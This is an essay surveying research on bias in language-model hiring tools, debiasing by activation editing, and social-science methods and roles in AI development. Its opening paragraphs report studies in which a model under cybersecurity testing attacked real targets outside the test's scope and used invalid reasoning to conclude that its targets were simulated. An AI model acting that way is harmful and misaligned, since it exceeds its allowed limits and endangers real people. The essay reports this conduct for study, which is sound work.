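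Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people or organizations. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally available models were off.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. They found that the model frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. While working on the task, it often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

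The cybersecurity model produced an explicit but faulty argument that its actions would do no harm, while the hiring models gave no sign that race or gender had affected their decisions. But both cases show the limits of asking a model about its norms. Even if a screening model correctly answers that race should not affect who gets an interview, an employer would still have to compare its decisions on matched résumés to find out whether race affects them.

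### Editing the activations

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove race and gender from the information that the models used. They looked for a direction in the activations that distinguished one group from another, then edited the activations so that every candidate had the same value along it. The method has four steps at each of the model's layers:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group.
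2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, so that a few highly variable numbers don't dominate, then scale the result to a length of one. This gives the direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model later processes a real résumé, move each activation along u until it reaches b.

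The researchers do the same for gender. For a single trait, with v as the original activation, the edit is

new activation = v − (v · u − b) × u

where v · u is the distance of v along the direction u.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, and u was (0.6, 0.8). If one group's average lies at 6 along this direction and the other's at 2, the midpoint is 4. A résumé with the activation (5, 5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is 3 past the midpoint. The edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.2, 2.6), which lies at 4. The edit moves every other résumé to 4 as well, so later calculations can't use this direction to tell the groups apart. It doesn't change the part of an activation at right angles to u.

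A simpler edit moves every activation to zero along u instead of to the midpoint. In early tests, this worked for two models but left two others, both versions of Google's Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers. Zero may have been too far from the values the Gemma models normally produce.

With the midpoint edit, gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios, but the edit still worked on real résumés with different company descriptions and hiring standards. It also reduced the bias from university affiliations, although the original scenarios had signaled race in other ways. This suggests the models were responding to race, not only to the universities' prestige or location.

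The table shows two possible drawbacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic hiring prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Candidates accepted before | Candidates accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
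| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was very small for two models but reached 3.7 points for the smallest. Acceptance rates barely changed in the simple prompts, where the models had not been biased, but some changed a lot in the realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. But the edit must also have made Gemma-3 12B less strict, because its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. If the model had gaps of 11 points by both race and gender, closing them by raising everyone to the level of the most favored group would raise the average by only 11 points.

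An employer could compensate by raising its standards, but only if it noticed the change. It would also want to know whether the edited model still chose the best-qualified people, which neither MMLU scores nor acceptance rates measure.

The researchers tested the edit only on four models whose internals are publicly available, and for two racial groups and two genders. The edit might not suit other traits. If it removed all information about disability, for example, a model might penalize a gap in someone's work history without accounting for the illness that caused it.

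### Do résumé experiments describe real hiring?

Employers don't necessarily use language models the way these experiments do. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, criticize earlier tests for reducing hiring to yes-or-no answers or salary figures. After interviewing several companies that use language models in hiring, they tested two tasks that are more typical: ranking résumés by how well they match a job posting and summarizing them for recruiters.

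Their results suggest that some apparent discrimination is part of a more general instability in the rankings. When they changed the first name on a top-five résumé to one associated with another race or gender, the résumé dropped out of the top five 46% of the time on average. But the rankings also changed when they used another name from the same group, swapped a few characters to imitate typing errors, or removed line breaks. Some of these changes had about as much effect as changing the candidate's race or gender. In such cases the ranking is unreliable for everyone, and correcting only for race and gender would leave most of the problem unsolved.

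Instability can also harm individuals without creating a gap between groups. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million résumé summaries with different names attached. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the candidate's fit for the job. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the assessment sometimes changed. When another model used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, these changes helped and hurt candidates from every group without consistently favoring any of them. An audit that compared only group averages could miss this, even though a different name might have changed a particular person's outcome.

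The objection is therefore a strong reason not to use these experiments to estimate how many people language models treat unfairly. Tan and colleagues describe their results as a test of vulnerability, not as real-world rates of discrimination. Wang and colleagues used résumés that stated race and disability openly, which most real ones don't, and required the models to choose one of two candidates. Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested.

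But the objection applies even more strongly to the simple tests in which models looked fair, because those tests were even less realistic. The bias appeared when researchers added realistic details, so a good result on a simple test is weak evidence that a hiring system treats people equally.

Employers also can't assume they know which groups a model will favor. The models in the American and Japanese experiments favored women, while those in Singapore mostly favored Chinese and Caucasian men and ranked Malay and Indian women lowest. In the tests by Seshadri and colleagues, one ranking model most often favored white women and another white men. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording in a job advertisement led models to favor non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit had the opposite effect. The same model can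 also favor different groups on different questions. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most of them recommended slightly lower pay for women. An employer that tried to correct the hiring preference by giving men a fixed bonus would widen the pay gap.

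## What can social science find that engineering tests miss?

An engineering test usually checks a model's answers against recorded labels, or its results for different groups against a fairness criterion. These checks can't show whether a label means what people think it means, how staff will use the answers, or whether anyone should build the system at all. Social scientists have methods for investigating each question.

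Suppose a phone company hires 300 call-center agents a year from 6,000 applicants. It asks its data team for a model that finds applicants "suitable for this job." Engineers can't train a model on that phrase, so someone has to turn it into a label.

### What abstraction leaves out

Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and to ignore everything else. This practice, called abstraction, lets them use the same code for many problems. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of whole social systems, such as courts and workplaces, so a test of the model alone can miss it. They describe five errors, which they call traps:

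- The framing trap is leaving out a part of the system that affects fairness. A developer may guarantee that a court's risk scores treat racial groups equally at certain cutoffs, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow some scores and ignore others.
- The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions are false. French engineers designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, partly because the engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or pay for electricity.
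- The formalism trap is replacing a social concept with a formula. It is illegal to fire someone because of their race, but it may be legal to fire the same person for another reason. A formula that counts only outcomes can't tell these cases apart.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people and values around it. If judges see a risk score at sentencing, they may focus on preventing new crimes and give less weight to purposes that have no score, such as rehabilitation.
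- The solutionism trap is assuming that the best answer involves technology. A court might build a model to predict who will miss a hearing without asking whether people miss hearings because they are poor.

The paper doesn't estimate how often developers make each error, so it works best as a list of things to check.

### Choosing what to predict

Problem formulation means turning a broad goal into a question one can answer with a model. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied how a large American e-commerce company did this. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews.

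Their main case is a subsidiary they call CarCorp. It collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads, but the meaning of "quality" kept changing:

1. The team first agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different standards, so the team decided to match each person with the dealer most likely to finance them. But few dealers shared their past decisions.
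3. Credit scores mattered a lot to dealers, so the team decided to predict those instead. It had approximate scores for about 100,000 people.
4. Market research suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the model only had to predict which side of 500 each person was on.

The final version failed because many people fell between 476 and 525, and the models could barely separate those above 500 from those below. The company eventually halted the project.

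An engineering test of how accurately the model predicted credit scores would not have shown how the change of target affected borrowers. The matching version would have given most people a chance with some dealer, but it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The version with a cutoff might have excluded everyone with scores below 500, including people whom some dealers would have financed, but it might also have led dealers to consider people unlike their previous customers. Passi and Barocas found that the team never explicitly debated these ethical differences, and that its choices depended much more on the cost and availability of data.

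The same thing could easily happen at the phone company. If it has complete records of how many calls each agent handles per hour and patchy records of everything else, it may end up defining "suitable" as "fast." A researcher who interviewed managers and agents first might find that the company's real problem is turnover, with half its new agents quitting within a year, mostly because their shifts change at short notice. A model trained to predict who stays would favor people who can tolerate those shifts, which could exclude many parents of young children. Giving agents more notice might solve the problem without a model.

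If the company does this and still wants help choosing among 6,000 applicants, it will need a label that measures how well people do the job.

### Checking what a label measures

Social scientists often study constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) propose that AI developers borrow measurement modeling from social science, which means stating how a construct relates to things people can observe, then testing those assumptions.

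The tests cover construct validity and construct reliability. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results each time it is applied to something that hasn't changed. For example, a statistical model gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was unreliable.

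A measure can also be reliable but wrong. One way to write this is

measurement = true value + bias + random error

Averaging many measurements reduces random error but not bias. Suppose agents at a phone company handle 12 calls an hour on the English line and 8 on the Spanish line, where problems take longer to solve because the company's help pages are only in English. Two agents are equally good, but one takes only English calls and the other, who is bilingual, spends half her time on each line. The first averages 12 calls an hour and the second 10. These figures are the same every month, so the measure is perfectly reliable. If the company labels everyone above 11 as suitable, the bilingual agent will always be labeled unsuitable.

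A model trained on this label could learn to mark down applicants who speak Spanish. Tests on the company's own records wouldn't reveal the problem. The company could fix the label by comparing agents only with others on the same line, but someone would first have to find out how it assigns calls.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a case where a simple check could have exposed a bad measure. The British benefits system, Universal Credit, calculated a person's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a one-month period that began when they made their claim. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits they needed. If the developers had calculated the same person's income with different starting dates, they might have noticed that the result changed.

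### From a broad idea to a score

Generative AI makes measurement harder because developers want to measure abstract and disputed qualities, such as whether a model's text is demeaning. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework from political science that divides measurement into four levels. The table shows their example next to the phone company's label.

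| Level | Demeaning text | "Suitable for this job" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people might mean | All the ways text can demean any social group | Fast, friendly, loyal, experienced, easy to manage and so on |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition | Specific patterns, such as comparing people to animals or diseases, applied to chosen groups | After six months, the agent solves callers' problems, keeps correct records and stays polite |
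| Measurement instrument: the procedure | Trained annotators count each pattern, following written guidelines | Trained raters listen to ten random calls per agent and give one point for each of the three qualities |
| Measurement: the result | The total number of patterns in each text | A score from 0 to 30 |

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI developers often skip the second level, defining the concept precisely. For example, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models started from broad definitions of a stereotype and left crowdworkers to interpret them. The crowdworkers might disagree about whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype, so it's unclear what the results measure.

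Writing down the definition also lets more people take part. An agent with no technical training can object that "stays polite" shouldn't require her to put up with abuse, but she would struggle to find that problem in a scoring program. In the other example, people with disabilities might point out that the list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational."

Before using the scores, the company should check their validity. Wallach and colleagues, like Jacobs and Wallach before them, divide this into seven parts.

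| Type of validity | What the phone company could ask |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to experienced agents? |
| Content | Do the three qualities cover the important parts of the job, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with another good measure of the same thing? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores mostly reflect something else, such as an agent's accent? |
| Predictive | Do customers of high-scoring agents call back less often? |
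| Hypothesis | Do scores rise after training, as they should if training works? |
| Consequential | What happens once the company uses the scores? Do agents start avoiding difficult callers? |

None of these checks is enough alone. Convergent validity can be especially misleading, because two measures with the same flaw will agree. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also use arrests to stand in for crimes.

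The company might replace its raters with a language model to save money. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same ideas to models used as judges. If a model gives the same call different scores on different days, it is unreliable. If it consistently gives lower scores to agents who speak a certain way, its scores lack validity. Researchers have also begun to use measurement modeling for tests that have little to do with fairness. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses it to examine tests of whether a model can tell which words refer to the same thing.

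Even if the label is valid, the company has scores only for the people it hired, so it can't tell how well the applicants it rejected would have done.

### Watching how people use the scores

Suppose the company now trains a model to predict these scores from applications. There are 500 applicants in each of two groups, and the model recommends 100 from each. A test of the model alone would find equal recommendation rates, but it would miss a disparity that arises when recruiters make the final choice. They invite 90 of the recommended applicants from the first group and only 70 from the second. The second group's invitation rate is 78% of the first's, just below the 80% threshold in American guidelines.

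The company's records might reveal the gap, but explaining it takes observation and interviews. A researcher who sits with the recruiters might learn that they skip people from one neighborhood because earlier hires from there were often late. Interviews with those hires might then show that the first bus arrives after the morning shift begins. In that case, starting the shift half an hour later might help, while retraining the model wouldn't.

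*AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (Oduro and Kneese, 2024) cites official reports on two crashes during public tests of self-driving vehicles. Both vehicles had appropriate safety features, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to.

### Testing for discrimination

Fieldwork can suggest that recruiters treat groups differently but can rarely prove it, because real applicants differ in many ways. In a correspondence experiment, researchers solve this problem by sending applications that are identical except for a detail such as the name. The phone company could run such applications first through the model alone, then through the whole process. If a gap appears only in the second test, the recruiters are responsible.

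Government agencies and community groups in the United States have long used related methods to test for discrimination in housing. Oduro and Kneese describe large studies supported by the Department of Housing and Urban Development that found discrimination against Black home buyers and tenants. They argue that researchers should now use similar methods on the algorithms that screen people for housing.

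These experiments have difficulty detecting small gaps when people make the decisions. A simple experiment would need about 13,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.1-point racial gap that Kline and colleagues found at large American employers. The phone company receives fewer than half that many in a year.

Second, correspondence experiments detect only different treatment of people who look the same on paper, so they can't detect a bad label. Such an experiment on the health-care algorithm that predicted costs would have found nothing wrong, because race wasn't an input and two patients whose records differed only in race would have received the same score.

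### Asking the people affected

Measurement cannot determine what a system should be for. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many debates about fairness formulas, including the one over COMPAS, are really disagreements about values. When experts conduct these debates in mathematics, the people a system affects find it harder to take part.

Participatory methods are meant to include those people. They range from surveys and focus groups to participatory action research, in which researchers and community members design and carry out a study together. Oduro and Kneese also describe audits in which users donate their data so that researchers can check it for discrimination. In another project, researchers at the University of Washington recorded their own use of generative AI over several months and found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of its output.

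At the phone company, current agents might say solving a caller's problem matters more than being polite, which would change the label. Applicants might object to the use of their home address, which would change the data. Both groups might say they don't want a model to rank applicants at all.

The usual criticism of public consultation is that organizations ask for opinions and then do what they had already planned. Oduro and Kneese use a definition of public participation that includes decision-making power, and many consultations don't meet it. Consultation without that power can still be useful, as when Amsterdam's Participation Council changed the variables in the city's welfare model, but it can also make a project look more democratic than it is.

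Giving participants a vote would raise the question of who gets to participate. Selbst and colleagues warn that developers may listen mainly to groups that already have a public voice or know the researchers. The phone company can easily invite its current agents to a meeting, but the people its model would reject are harder to find and may have more at stake.

### Two arguments for involving social scientists

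Two papers from 2019 called for more social science in AI, but for different purposes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) wanted help with alignment, which they define as making AI systems reliably do what people want. Developers can train a model on people's answers to questions about what is better or worse. The model's behavior then depends on the quality of those answers, which can suffer from people's biases and gaps in knowledge.

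One possible remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Hearing a true answer defended and attacked may help the judge recognize it, even if the judge lacks the knowledge to find it alone. If judges are easily misled, though, debate could make their biases worse. In 2019, AI systems couldn't hold realistic debates, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played all the roles. These would test whether some people are better judges than others, whether training helps, and whether groups judge better than individuals. When OpenAI announced their paper, it said it was hiring full-time social scientists for this research.

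The paper describes a few informal trials of debate. In one, two people argued about whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could check only single pixels. The honest player usually won. In another, experts debated a question about theoretical computer science, and the non-expert judge believed the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest expert hadn't noticed. Letting a judge ask questions throughout fixed this in the next trial. These trials are too small to show that debate works, but they suggest that its format matters.

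Irving and Askell also suggest adding a debate to a hiring experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés with names that sounded white or African American. If someone had to argue against a candidate because of their name, the argument might sound so obviously racist that some judges would reject it. More recent evidence makes this less promising. When language models treated identical résumés differently by race, their explanations never mentioned race, so a judge would have had no obviously racist argument to reject.

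In *AI's social sciences deficit*, Sloane and Moss (2019) call for social scientists to study how AI causes harm in society. They object to framing social problems only in terms of numbers that researchers can study in the laboratory or through thought experiments. They argue that AI engineers should draw on all the social sciences, including those that use qualitative methods.

A researcher at the phone company who followed Irving and Askell might test whether recruiters can recognize a good agent, and whether training or better questions would help. One who followed Sloane and Moss might ask how the company came to have a slow Spanish line and unpredictable shifts, and who suffers as a result. Better recruiters wouldn't fix either problem, because they only choose among applicants for the job as it exists. But the company still has to choose someone, so it also needs to know whether its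 recruiters judge well.

The two arguments also differ on how to handle disagreement. Irving and Askell mainly discuss how to learn one person's values, because they think even that is hard. They expect people to keep disagreeing after careful thought, and suggest that an AI system can usually respond safely by doing nothing or asking people to deliberate more. This makes sense when a decision could be catastrophic. But in hiring, doing nothing leaves applicants without work, so the company has to decide whose view of the job counts.

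Research since then suggests that collecting more human judgments doesn't settle this. In Dönmez and Falenska's review, 75 of the 281 papers treated alignment as optimizing for people's preferences. The available preference data largely shaped this work, which seldom directly modeled the values or norms behind the preferences. Across the literature, researchers often didn't clearly define whose judgments a model should follow. An annotator may prefer one answer to another because of a broad goal such as equality, a rule of good manners, or a belief that the other answer is morally wrong, but training a model only on the choice leaves out the reason.

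### Can engineers use the findings?

*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) supports a broad approach to AI's social effects, but says that social scientists' frameworks can be too complex and vague to act on. Engineers have to choose some measure of fairness, and it doesn't help them to hear that fairness is contested or that society needs a different economic system.

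This criticism is fair when a study ends with a general warning. But the methods above can produce specific instructions, as the phone company example shows.

| Method | What the engineer might receive | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | A statement that the company should fix its shifts first, and that the model should predict quality of work instead of speed | The decision to build, and the target |
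| Measurement modeling | A definition of good work, a scoring guide and the results of the validity checks | The target and the training data |
| Fieldwork and interviews | A list of the points where recruiters override the model, with their reasons | The data the company records, and what a fairness test must cover |
| Correspondence experiments | The size of any gap at each stage, with a margin of error | The model's inputs, the recruiters' instructions, or the decision to keep using the model |
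| Participatory methods | Agreed aims, and a list of data the company may not use | The target, the data, or the decision to proceed |

*Design Matters* (Arco and Loeckx, 2025) draws on more than 35 applied AI projects and still lists as open questions how to turn information about a system's context into design decisions and how to tell whether those decisions improve outcomes.

There is also little direct evidence that teams with social scientists build better systems. Oduro and Kneese write that early research shows significantly better outcomes when developers use such approaches. But they cite a conceptual chapter, a book about racism in search engines and a book about the surveillance of truck drivers, none of which compares teams with and without this expertise. The case for involving social scientists rests mainly on examples of failures they uncovered or plausibly could have prevented.

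Another complaint is that social research is slow. Jacobs and Wallach admit that checking reliability and validity can take a long time. Wallach and colleagues reply that a team can use their framework without consulting any social scientists, though they advise against this when the stakes are high. They think outside experts help most when a team defines a concept and when it checks the results, so a company with a small budget could involve them only at those stages. Skipping this work can also waste time. Amsterdam spent about four years on its welfare model before abandoning it.

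AI might make some of the research faster. *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (Crockett, 2026) describes researchers' hopes of using it to gather, analyze and simulate data about people. Automatic transcription could save the phone company's researcher weeks of typing. Simulated agents are riskier, because a language model simulating a call-center worker may have no information about this company's buses or its Spanish line.

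Social science also has a problem with replication. When a large group of researchers repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, only 36% of the repeats produced a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. This is a serious concern for the kind of research on human judgment that Irving and Askell propose, because developers would use its findings to train many different systems. Developers should repeat an experiment before relying on it. The evidence from correspondence experiments is stronger, since researchers have run well over a hundred of them.

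Fieldwork is harder to repeat than an engineering test, but a company often doesn't need the findings to be true anywhere else. If a researcher reports that bilingual agents get slower calls, an engineer can check the company's phone records the same day. Another call center may not have the same problem, so its records would need to be checked too.

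## Which roles let social scientists change a system?

A researcher who discovers that the phone company's bilingual agents get slower calls can improve its hiring model only if she does so before the engineers have built it around the wrong label, and only if someone acts on what she reports. Both depend on her role. She might work inside the engineering team, belong to a central group that advises many teams, work as an outside consultant or auditor, or sit on a board that can stop a release.

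### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Timing | Access | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher embedded in the team | From the planning stage | Meetings, data and unfinished work | Usually advice only | Low, because she shares the team's manager and deadlines |
| Central responsible-AI group | Often at set stages of a project | Many projects, with less detail about each | Depends on company policy | Moderate, since its members work outside the team but for the same employer |
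| Outside consultant or auditor | Often just before release or after a complaint | Whatever the contract allows | Advice only | Higher, though the client usually pays and may control publication |
| Review board that can stop a release | At fixed checkpoints | Mostly what teams submit | Can block a release | Depends on who appoints and removes its members |

These are typical terms, and a company can change them, as pymetrics did for the outside researchers who studied its models.

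At the phone company, an embedded researcher would be present when the engineers chose calls per hour as their label, and could ask how the company assigns calls. An auditor who arrived a month before launch would find a model that already predicted this label well, and correcting the label would mean starting again. A review board might never hear about the Spanish line unless the team mentioned it. But the embedded researcher would find it hardest to object, because she would be delaying the work of people she sees every day.

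Schiff and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which everyone assumes that someone else is responsible. Engineers may think their job is to make a safe, good-quality product, and managers may think theirs is to earn revenue. Both may leave social effects to specialists, who often only advise, without real influence. Amsterdam's welfare model had many advisers, but the project continued for 20 months after the Participation Council told the city to stop.

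### Embedded ethics in health care

McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, propose that ethicists work alongside the developers of medical AI from the start. By "ethicist" they mean anyone trained to analyze ethical issues in technology, including sociologists and anthropologists. Their guidance amounts to four steps:

1. Before development begins, the team agrees how often the ethicist and developers will meet, who makes the final decisions, and how they will handle disagreements.
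2. The ethicist attends regular meetings during planning, design, programming and testing. Calling her only when developers notice a problem isn't enough, because they may not notice it.
3. When an issue comes up, she explains it, states which ethical theory she is relying on and why it suits the project, and sets out several defensible options.
4. The team records its decision, its reasons and any remaining disagreement, and publishes as much of this as confidentiality allows.

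Their model for a full-time role is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute. She attended lab meetings, co-wrote papers and helped draft research protocols.

*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes seven projects in which researchers, mostly at the Technical University of Munich, tried this. In the first stage, the embedded researchers learn about the technology, identify who has a stake in it and agree on their own role. During development, they observe and interview the team and the people affected, then report back quickly enough for the team to respond. In the last stage, they check what the team did about each issue and help publish the system's limitations. The table shows some results.

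| Project | What the embedded researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain implants | Studied how neuroscientists and patients interacted | They found that trials needed plans for what happens to patients and implants afterward |
| Software for medical dilemmas | Looked for relevant variables missing from the data | The team added variables, so that the software would not consider life expectancy alone |
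| Robots for older people | Held focus groups with nursing students, and workshops with nurses and engineers | The students suggested setups the engineers hadn't considered, and the workshop produced a framework for the remaining work |
| Diagnosis of skin disease | Ran workshops on what a model should and shouldn't be used for | The team published a summary of the model's uses and limits with its paper |
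| Chest X-rays | Compared errors by combinations of sex, race and age | They found that the model did especially badly for older women |

These changes are mostly to plans, inputs and documents. Finding that a model fails older women is useful, but patients benefit only if someone then improves the model or stops a hospital from using it. Willem and colleagues also assess their own projects, which are all research consortia, and have no similar projects without embedded researchers for comparison.

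The approach is expensive. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time position for the whole project, and suggest that teams with less money fund the role only for particular phases. They also found that engineers often wanted the embedded researchers to judge whether the research was ethical, as an ethics board would. Without a clear agreement about the role, such requests could leave little time for studying the technology.

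### Questioning decisions as engineers make them

Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) focuses on the small decisions that engineers make every day. Erik Fisher developed it in response to a 2003 American law that called for nanotechnology research to include work on the technology's social effects. Lawmakers had seen ethics programs in genetics run alongside the laboratories with little influence on them.

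According to Smolka and Fisher, in *Technology assessment in science and engineering*, a social scientist or humanities scholar usually joins a laboratory for 12 weeks and regularly discusses upcoming decisions with each participant. Suppose an engineer at the phone company has to decide what to do with applications that leave out the dates of past jobs. A session would have four parts:

1. The engineer names the decision, which is how to handle missing dates.
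2. He lists what matters to him: accuracy and next week's deadline. The researcher asks who else would care about the result, and he realizes that people who took time off to raise children may have left out dates.
3. He lists his alternatives. He had planned to delete the incomplete applications, but he could also ask for the dates or train the model without them.
4. He considers the likely outcomes. Deleting the applications is quickest but could exclude many parents, and asking for the dates would take two weeks.

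Fisher calls gradual changes of this kind "midstream modulation," because they happen after managers have set a project's goals but before the product reaches the public. At first, social factors such as the deadline influence the engineer without his noticing (de facto modulation). He may then become aware of them (reflexive modulation) and change what he does (deliberate modulation).

Researchers have carried out more than 80 of these studies, and some led to concrete changes. In Fisher's pilot, a nanotechnology researcher became concerned about contamination and waste and switched to a less harmful catalyst. *Nanotechnology and Society* says that the study was meant only to make researchers aware that they could alter their decisions, and that it didn't hamper their research.

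In *STIR*, Fisher and Guston (2011) report on ten doctoral students who each planned to study two laboratories. Scientists often denied at first that they had any choices to make. One laboratory director said, "We don't really make decisions around here," but a participant in a discussion about such choices later exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" In one laboratory, several people started wearing lab coats again after a student asked about safety. In another, the scientists started a newsletter for patients.

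Other discussions were less successful. One researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the city's ordinary trash and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste. The group couldn't decide, and he said the discussion might have been a "waste of time." Changes also didn't always last. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only the changes connected to what the graduate student involved wanted from the research had lasted.

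Two newer studies used the same method. For *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) recruited five early-career scientists in Germany, one of whom left for lack of time. One participant first described talking to the public as time lost from the laboratory, but after 12 weeks planned to present results at an open day. Another redistributed project money within a research group. For *Broadening Participation in STEM*, Pickering and Fisher (2026) worked with three student interns on a project to bring internet access to homes in Phoenix. One intern, who was writing setup instructions, began to consider how a high school student would understand them.

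The evidence shows that regular questioning can change what engineers notice and sometimes what they do. The evidence that it improves their products is much weaker. The samples are small, there are no comparison groups, and many of the recorded changes are things people said or planned. Fisher also co-wrote most of these accounts of his own method.

Another limitation matters for fairness. In the standard version of STIR, the questioner doesn't introduce values or suggestions, so the discussion depends on what the engineers bring up. If nobody on the phone company's team thinks of the Spanish line, it may not come up in 12 weeks of questions. In a second version, the social scientist can raise new concerns, but Smolka and Fisher know of few, if any, published studies designed this way.

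### Why companies ignore good advice

The laboratories in these studies had invited the social scientists in. Interviews with people who do similar work inside companies are less encouraging.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations. They found that most organizations acted on responsible AI only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and often after the damage was done. It was unclear who was accountable, and incentives rewarded other goals.

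Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) interviewed and held workshops with 23 practitioners at 17 companies about how different professions work together on fairness. Much of the effort went into "bridging" between professions, such as explaining a statistical measure to a designer or a user's complaint to an engineer. Companies provided few resources or incentives for this work, so some practitioners attached fairness checks to processes their companies already required, such as privacy reviews. They worried that this would compromise their aims. For example, privacy reviewers at the phone company might check whether it stores home addresses securely but not whether a model should use them.

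Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethical concerns because the companies were organized around product launches and measured success with numbers that those concerns didn't fit. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on. They had little formal authority, so they had to persuade colleagues one at a time. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalized groups.

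Interviews can't show how products would have turned out under other arrangements, and people with frustrating jobs may be more willing to talk about them. But all three studies found that a lack of knowledge was often not the main obstacle. A company can expect similar results if it hires a skilled researcher but gives her no say over launches and judges her team by how fast it ships.

Early involvement may also make commercial sense. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes three researchers who embedded themselves with software developers at a multinational fashion company between October 2019 and December 2023. One of them, Arvind Karunakaran, links the disappointing results of many corporate AI projects to the earliest interactions between developers and other employees. His point is about whether projects deliver what a company paid for, but the same early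 conversations could also help make them fair.

### An experiment on biased programmers and biased data

None of these studies can separate the effect of a role from the effect of the people and companies that choose it. Assigning roles at random would separate the two. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) used random assignment to test several other ways of reducing bias.

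Researchers had about 400 machine learning engineers build models to predict people's math scores from details on a job application. Most were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer applied their model to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions in total. To test for discrimination, the researchers also included applicants who were identical except for gender.

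The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups:

- The first got training data with realistic gaps in who was included, like the phone company's missing scores for rejected applicants.
- The second got data without these gaps.
- The third got the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for the gaps.

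Biased data turned out to be the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers themselves, who worked longer and responded more to rewards when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias. But most didn't follow it, and the group's models ended up worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. (The engineers who understood the guide may also have been more skilled to begin with, so their success doesn't prove that the guide caused it.)

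Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. Mixed teams could still be valuable because engineers of the same gender, particularly men, tended to make similar errors. Averaging the predictions of two models with equally large errors on average and an error correlation of r multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + r)/2, so the variance falls by 25% when r is 0.5 and by 50% when r is 0.

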